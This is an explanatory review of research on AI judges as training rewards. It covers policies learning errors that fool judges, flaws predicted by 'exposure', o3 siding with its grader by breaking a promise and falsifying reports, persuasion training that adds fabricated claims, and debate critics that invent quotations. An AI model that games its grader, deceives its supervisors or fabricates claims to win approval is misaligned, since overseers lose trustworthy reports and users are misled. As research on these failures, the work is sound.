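The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed $1-a$. The maximum gap is 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

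The study deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which matters for interpreting the main result. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model got right about 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

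However, the gap can be small even when the judge misses most of the model's mistakes. In one of the tests with reasoning, the model was right about 84% of the time, but the judge accepted 54% of its wrong answers. The gap was small because the model gave few wrong answers ($0.16 \times 0.54 \approx 0.09$). The judge would be little help to a user who wants to know when such an agent has failed.

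Large gaps can also arise when reasoning isn't suppressed, if the task is hard enough. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them itself. With one program per problem, the gap was 0.20. When the model selected the program it judged best out of 16, the gap grew to 0.59, but the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

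Inflation doesn't happen in every run either. In the study's repeat of the mathematics experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs, with no real change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. The five runs differed only in their random seed, so a single training run that turns out well is weak evidence that a judge is safe to use.

### Why other judges made the same mistakes

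If the trained model had merely learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught its errors. The study had several other models mark the same answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

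The other judges played no part in the training, but they all accepted more wrong answers after it. Even though the panel required a unanimous vote, it accepted 55% of wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama did alone. These figures come from the run with the mildest result, and the panel's average over three runs was 65%.

A panel works best when its members make unrelated mistakes. If these three judges' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers ($0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92$). Their mistakes overlapped because each judge reacted to how plausible an answer looked.

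Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The accuracy of the answers didn't change. The policy had learned to produce errors that convinced judges in general.

### Making the judge answer first

When the study told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject any answer it was unsure about, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. This false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the study then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

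The reason is that a wrong answer now passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If the judge solves a share $s$ of the problems on which the policy was wrong, then

$$f \le 1 - s$$

The judge could solve 93% of the problems, so if it had worked independently, it would have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted 71.9% of them, which shows that telling the judge to work independently wasn't enough, and that seeing the policy's answer influenced its own.

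A stricter version hides the policy's answer until the judge has finished. When used as a training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflated scores, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The remedy also had an unusual advantage in this experiment, because the same model solved 93% of the problems as the judge but only about 20% as the policy, with its reasoning switched off. An agent already working at the limit of its ability could not do so much better as a judge. If the judge could solve only 20% of the problems, the false-positive rate could be as high as 80% under the formula. In the programming test, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 when Qwen3-8B was the judge. With the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

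Many decisions don't have a single right answer. When an agent bargains for a car, $6,500 and $6,700 may both be sensible offers, so a judge that commits to $6,500 has no good reason to reject $6,700. Good poker players deliberately vary what they do with the same hand, so a different move is not evidence of a mistake. A judge could instead commit to something more general, such as the most the car is worth, before it reads the agent's offer. The study suggests judges of open-ended work might commit to written criteria or runnable tests, but leaves this to future research. Debate, in which an opponent looks for the error, is a separate approach.

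### When a judge rejects good answers

The judges discussed so far did damage by accepting bad answers, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that judges that reject good answers can teach an agent to misjudge what it knows. Yue and Vance trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5. The task is a simple form of self-evaluation, because answering had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

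One strict AI judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, in a training set of 750 questions. After training, Llama 3.1 8B answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered about 94% of the questions it had refused.

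To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts from a version of the judge that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, then changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers about capitals of former states. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions in this category when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The models also refused most of the category when trained on a majority vote of five judges, made as strict as the original judge, because the judges shared the same doubt.

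Overall accuracy and refusal rate would not have revealed the problem. These models refused about as often as models whose correct answers had been rejected at random, but their refusals were concentrated in certain categories. An agent can therefore look well calibrated on average and still be badly underconfident about one kind of decision.

Even accurate verdicts did little to improve the models' self-knowledge. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with an untrained one that wrote 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" to the questions where its answers agreed least. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, on a scale of 0 to 100. Models trained on the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Training had mostly taught the models to use, in a single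 attempt, uncertainty that they already had.

A model trained by a lenient judge memorised individual wrong answers that the judge had accepted, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This seems to conflict with the mathematics study, where errors appeared on questions outside the training set. A likely explanation is that a tidy, plausible style of working can be used on any problem, while a wrong capital is useful for only one question. Yue and Vance did find that style spreads to new questions, where models trained by a judge that favoured long answers gave longer answers in all eight runs.

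### Predicting which flaw an agent will exploit

A judge may have many flaws, and an agent won't necessarily find the worst one first. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple prediction. A flaw can be reinforced only if the policy produces it and the judge then accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times f$$

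Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the flaw, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of responses is rewarded less than once per step.

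The study covered 14 known kinds of response that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct. The judges could see the correct answer, so the problem is not limited to judges that lack it. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced such responses by itself (19 times in 174,760). The researchers therefore added examples to a short round of preliminary training, varying the amount from run to run, to separate how common each kind of response was from how well it worked on the judge. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using a judge's verdict as the only reward.

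Of the 33 main runs with added examples, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the flaw that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers added just two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

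When the researchers repeated four runs with one flaw blocked by a fixed rule, the policy exploited another flaw in each run. In three of the four, exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit. When the blocked flaw was the one the policy had exploited first in the original run, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, which helps explain this. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses early in training, so an accepted empty response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. In the school mathematics study, too, the risk was greatest on problems where honest attempts usually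 failed.

Exposure predicts only the first flaw. In several runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often later took over. Lyu and colleagues also tested only one small policy, with integer answers and known flaws that they had to make artificially common. A larger agent might find an unknown flaw. Still, they needed only 4,000 sample responses from each starting policy and setting to measure how often the flaws appeared, so this check takes little compute compared with a failed training run.

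The results also suggest caution about choosing a judge by its accuracy. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, similarly warn that a reward model's accuracy in tests may not match its usefulness in training. However, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, across 12 pairings of judge and policy, policies tended to exploit a judge less deeply if it was initially better at telling good answers from bad, as measured by AUROC. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

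### Do models learn to side with their grader?

An agent could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, rather than only learning to exploit a particular flaw. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI developed a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences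 are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader prefers single}) - P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader prefers double})$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its leadership would have a negative gap. The documents have to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences, because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model that saw them there might recognise that it was being tested.

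*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The average gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less.

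A further experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task (leadership wants honesty) | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty (leadership wants the task finished) | 24% | 9% |

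In both cases, the late version did what the documents said the grader rewarded. When they said it rewarded finished tasks, the model broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. When they said it rewarded honesty, the rate fell to 9%, so the model's honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it expected a reward for it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

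In one published example, the late version reasoned that using the tool would be "explicit deception" and then used it. It had judged its action correctly, so more accurate self-evaluation would not have kept it honest. The example also suggests that when an agent is asked whether it has succeeded and thinks the question is part of its grading, it may give the answer it expects the grader to reward, regardless of what it has concluded about its work.

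The researchers checked their method on models with known tendencies. On one coding choice, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Similar training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the versions tested differ from the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also did not compare AI judges with graders that check real results, such as software tests. Their findings are therefore evidence about training against automatic graders in general. It is still unknown whether models trained with an AI judge are more likely to side with their grader than models trained with a program that checks answers.

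## Does winning over an AI audience make an agent better at the real task?

An AI that marks mathematics can be wrong, because the answer to a problem doesn't depend on who marks it. An AI audience has an easier job, because a simulated customer only has to pick the product it would rather buy, and a simulated voter the candidate it would rather support. These choices can still mislead an agent, either because real people would have chosen differently or because a popular message can be false. Experiments with sales pitches mostly show false messages winning approval, while experiments with role-played conversations show AI ratings that people don't share.

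### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Each message started from real material: a product description from Amazon, a congressional candidate's biography or a news article. The instructions told the model to be persuasive while staying faithful to this material. Training had three steps:

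1. The model writes two messages about the same item, along with its reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different character descriptions, read both messages, write down their thoughts and pick one.
3. The model learns from the message that the majority preferred.

El and Zou tried two versions of the last step. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning behind it, and the researchers discard the loser. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each of the twenty people thought. If $a$ is the item, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the messages, $m_y$ is the winner and $t_i$ is one person's thoughts, training minimises

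$$-\log \pi(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Training with only the first term is rejection fine-tuning. Adding the second term also teaches the model to expect its customers' reactions. For example, if customers found a pitch vague about battery life, the model learns to expect that complaint.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained version for the simulated audience's votes on 1,024 new items per task. The table shows how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%, which would be a tie.

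| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

Even the largest gain means winning 57.5% of contests, so these are modest improvements. Qwen hardly improved at sales.

GPT-4o checked the same models' messages for several kinds of harm. These are the results for text feedback:

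| Share of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Relative change | Llama before | Llama after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
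| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell from about 80 posts to 57. Some of the increases look larger as percentages than as counts. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation means about 49 posts in 1,024 instead of 17, and Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation means about three extra pitches.

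The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The election figures in the summary also combine results from different models: the gain in votes is Llama's, while the increases in disinformation and populism are Qwen's. Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model.

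### Did people agree with the simulated customers?

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

The match is this close partly by luck, since sampling error alone is about three points either way. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although up to 19 people judged each pair, so the reported p-value of 0.00016 somewhat overstates the evidence. The result also covers only one model and one task. Still, the simulated customers seem to have been a fair guide to what people find appealing, and the trained model learned more than the quirks of GPT-4o mini.

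A pitch can appeal to customers even when the product description doesn't support it. In one published example, the product was a Garmin watch case whose description did not mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone. A customer who reads only the pitches has no reason to doubt the silicone claim and may well like it.

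This differs from the school mathematics experiment, where the judge accepted wrong answers and a more accurate one would have helped. The simulated customers judged the pitches' appeal accurately, giving much the same answers as real shoppers. But their feedback contained no information about whether the pitches were true, because they didn't see the original product description.

A small preference for invented details is enough to teach a model to invent them. Suppose that in some pairs of pitches only one contains a false feature, and that each of the twenty customers independently prefers that pitch with a probability of 55%. If a coin toss settles ties, the false pitch wins the majority vote about 67% of the time. About two thirds of the training examples from these pairs would then contain the false feature, even though every customer voted for the pitch they preferred.

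El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims because they have information that a simulated audience lacks. A shop that trained its agent on returns and complaints as well as sales might also notice the missing silicone, but only after customers had bought the case.

### Film characters, AI-scored harms and small models

The simulated people were an odd sample of the public, because their character descriptions came from a dataset that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models' win rates rose by similar or larger amounts, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, while election disinformation did not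 change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The makeup of the audience seems to affect which harms appear.

The measures of harm are also rough. The check for disinformation tests only whether a message contains numbers that are missing from the source. It caught a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would miss an invented quotation and would flag a correct figure that the model drew from its training data. The check for populism searches for phrases such as "fight for the people", which a real candidate might use.

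People reviewed 20 examples for each check and agreed with GPT-4o on 18, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. Twenty examples are too few to test a check for such rare harms. GPT-4o wrongly flagged none of the ten honest sales pitches, but a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches would usually do the same, and GPT-4o flagged about 1% of the untrained Qwen's pitches. Repeating the check also changed the results. For Qwen's sales pitches, one repeat gave a rate of 0.98% before training and another gave 0.98% after. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, since every repeat gave less than 1.8% before training and more than 4.6% after.

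There is some evidence that capability alone doesn't prevent misleading claims, though larger models might still behave better than these two. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents in a simulated market and classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. A model's capability did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. The researchers did not train these models, so the result doesn't show that training for an audience's approval would make large models worse.

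Lying doesn't always help an agent win, either. In an experiment described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. But in tests without this rewriting, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that most agents already deceived by default, and that GPT-5 lied more when permitted to deceive but didn't win more often. An agent that learns from results should learn to tell the lies that help it win, so it may end up lying less.

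### Can a persuasive agent recognise its own inventions?

Text feedback trains a model to predict how an audience will react to its messages, which is a form of self-evaluation. El and Zou did not measure how accurate these predictions were. In direct contests, models trained with text feedback only slightly outperformed those trained by rejection fine-tuning, with average win rates of 50.2% in sales, 51.2% in elections and 51.6% on social media. When El and Zou trained GPT-4o mini, which also played the audience, text feedback did slightly worse than rejection fine-tuning with the original characters as customers. Perhaps a model gains little from studying the tastes of an audience it can already imitate. El and Zou also warn that text feedback may mainly teach a model to match the audience's style.

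Even perfect predictions of this kind would not measure the agent's honesty. An agent selling a used car might correctly predict that the phrase "one careful owner" will persuade the buyer, without knowing whether the claim is true.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this more directly. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade an AI juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. No defence lawyer argued against the prosecutor.

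After 100 steps of GRPO, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised a sceptical juror's probability from 10% to about 96% on average, compared with 59% before training. It also made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one. A model with 8 billion parameters changed similarly. The tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief included fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between the two kinds.

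The researchers then collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked each version of the model whether they were true. Given the same claims, later versions accepted more of them as true, even though the fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of their prosecution than when asked separately.

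Training these models to make an AI audience believe them made them more persuasive but worse at recognising claims they had made up. However, every claim in this test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also do worse, even if it could still rank true claims above false ones.

When Wei and colleagues added training in spotting fabrications, the models became almost perfect at it but used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics per game as before. Penalising those tactics cut them by more than half, but it made the models somewhat less persuasive and did not clearly improve their ability to spot fabrications. As in the tests of o3, an agent can judge an action correctly and still take it.

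### When AI ratings rise faster than human ones

People agreed with the AI audience in the sales experiment. But in a series of experiments on social skills, people agreed less and less with the AI that rated the conversations.

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an environment in which two agents play characters with private goals. The goals may conflict, as when one character wants to buy an antique chair for $80 and the other wants to sell it for $90, or they may call for cooperation. GPT-4 then scores each character on seven qualities, including how far it achieved its goal, which is scored from 0 to 10. When models played the characters, GPT-4's goal scores had a correlation of 0.71 with people's. Where the two differed, GPT-4's score was more often the higher one.

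That was before anyone trained an agent on the scores. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, did so with Mistral-7B:

1. GPT-4 writes new scenarios and goals.
2. Two agents act out each scenario ten times with different characters. Both are copies of GPT-4 in "behaviour cloning" and copies of the model in training in "self-reinforcement".
3. GPT-4 scores how well each character achieved its goal.
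4. The model learns to imitate the characters with the highest scores. Self-reinforcement keeps the top 20% for each scenario.

Despite its name, self-reinforcement relies on GPT-4's scores, and the model never judges itself. The best agent went through behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement. To test the agents, GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations from difficult scenarios, in which each agent talked to GPT-3.5:

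| Agent | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 as the agent | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The best agent scored almost as high as GPT-4 when GPT-4 did the rating, but about one point lower when people did. Training raised the scores given by GPT-4 by 2.46 points and those given by people by 1.40, so human ratings showed a little over half of the improvement. With only 28 conversations, the human gain is itself uncertain (p = 0.059), and Wang and colleagues do not report a test of whether the difference between the raters grew.

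The difference grew most after behaviour cloning, so GPT-4 may have favoured agents that had learned to sound like it. But GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points, so favouring its own style can't easily explain all 1.42 points. Selecting the highest-scoring conversations probably contributed too, because these tend to include ones that GPT-4 overrated.

Human raters also found that GPT-3.5 achieved more of its own goals when it talked to the best agent than when it talked to the untrained one (5.55 versus 2.98). The agent's progress therefore did not come at its partner's expense, as it can when sellers compete for the same customer.

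### Have later methods closed the gap?

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent feedback on each remark. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and estimates how much each remark contributed to the outcome. If a character's goal score is 9 and GPT-4o puts one remark's contribution at 0.5, that remark gets a score of 4.5. The full method scores each remark in a similar way for building the relationship and for gaining knowledge, then rescales all three scores and averages them. A reward model learns to predict this average and then provides the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B.

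Using GPT-4o's judgement of the whole conversation is sensible, because a remark's effect may appear only later, but it doesn't guarantee that the remarks are honest. As Yu and colleagues point out, a misleading claim can help an agent get a better deal, and none of the three scores measures honesty. SOTOPIA's score for following social rules might detect some lies, but it is not part of the final reward.

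They tested for reward hacking by changing the AI evaluator and the agent's conversation partner, using five of each, and the improvement survived. They also collected human ratings:

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Goal score for each remark | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
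| All three scores for each remark | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

People also rated the new agent highest, so its improvement was not limited to the AI evaluator's ratings. But adding the two extra scores raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 points and the human rating by only 0.09. GPT-4o's ratings became more correlated with people's, which made them a better guide to which conversations were good. The gap between the two sets of ratings also grew, so GPT-4o's became less accurate about how good the conversations were.

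In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to vary how much they reason before speaking. The reward came from an AI evaluator, and an early version of it led the agents to give longer answers without better strategies, so the researchers added a penalty for length. The final Llama agent scored 8.06 on the hard scenarios when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. Three human annotators also preferred the new method to its rivals, and the researchers found no sign of reward hacking. However, the annotators compared agents in pairs, so their preferences don't show whether the score of 8.06 was too generous.

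None of these studies asked the agents to rate their own conversations. If the best SOTOPIA-RL agent had learned to predict GPT-4o's scores perfectly, it would overrate itself by almost two points on average compared with human ratings. It would still distinguish its better conversations from its worse ones fairly well. For some goals, such as buying a chair for $80, it would not need a rating because the transcript shows whether the character succeeded. But the transcript can't settle whether two friends have repaired their friendship, and even the human raters in the original SOTOPIA study agreed with one another only moderately.

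## Which checks keep the judge reliable during training?

The AI juror in the Old Bailey experiment heard a prosecutor but no defence, and the judges of school mathematics read solutions with nobody to point out the mistakes. Debate training adds an opponent. Other checks bring in information from outside the conversation, such as a correct answer or a person's opinion. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, but the debate experiments also show what agents learn when an AI decides who wins.

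### How debate training works

Researchers proposed training AI systems through debate in 2018. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a simple version at Google DeepMind in August 2026. One model plays both sides:

1. As the proposer, it reasons privately about a mathematics problem and then writes a solution.
2. As the critic, it reads the problem and the written solution, and argues that the solution is wrong.
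3. A weaker model, whose weights never change, reads both texts and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest.

If $v$ of the eight votes go to the proposer, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{proposer}} = \frac{v}{8}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{v}{8}$$

A six-to-two vote gives the proposer a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and both rewards train the same model. Apart from penalties for breaking format and length rules, the two rewards always sum to one, so one side can gain only if the other loses.

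The judge may be able to confirm a specific mistake that the critic points out, even if it would not have found the mistake by itself. If so, a wrong solution becomes harder to defend, and the proposer can win most easily by being right. In an article with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that users would see only the proposer's first answer. They accept that the critic may lie, because its purpose is to improve that answer.

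### A small gain and a more important one

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model served as the proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy with the judge alone and with rewards for correct answers.

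| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Correct answers were worth 4.7 points more than the judge alone, and debate gained 2.1 of them:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage is much less certain than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the percentage would be about 23%. If the true peak with correct answers were 75.9%, the lower end of its own interval, the percentage would be about 66%. The intervals are also too narrow, because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

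After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The researchers could find each peak in accuracy only because they had the correct answers. A developer who relies on an AI judge usually lacks those answers and sees only the judge's approval, which is highest after accuracy has already fallen. That developer will probably stop training at the wrong time, so it matters whether stopping late does harm.

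Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts $a$ correct solutions and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ wrong ones and rejects $d$, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

In an invented example, 75 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.58. Later it accepts 74 correct solutions and 22 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but the MCC falls to 0.24 because the judge rejects just three wrong solutions, down from 15.

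In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to add such remarks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

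### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

Instructions did not work as a substitute for the limit. When one prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, the critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution gives votes to the opponent.

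Results were worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the proposer reply brought the weaker judge's accuracy nearly back to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

Competition mathematics also suits debate because each problem has one correct answer. Even so, a critic that finds a faulty step has not proved the final answer wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when correctness is partly a matter of opinion.

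*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment from around the same time. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With a weak judge, debate produced better solutions than the judge alone, but worse ones than rewards for correct answers. The critic, however, learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and attacked it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

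Solutions kept improving while the judge got worse, possibly because training needs only a difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive five times as much reward on average.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
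| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the policy's own starting model |
| Problems | Hard for the starting policy | Mostly within its ability |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Who speaks last | Critic, in the main version | Critic |
| Repetition | Several runs | One random seed |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer than without debate | Rejected more correct solutions |

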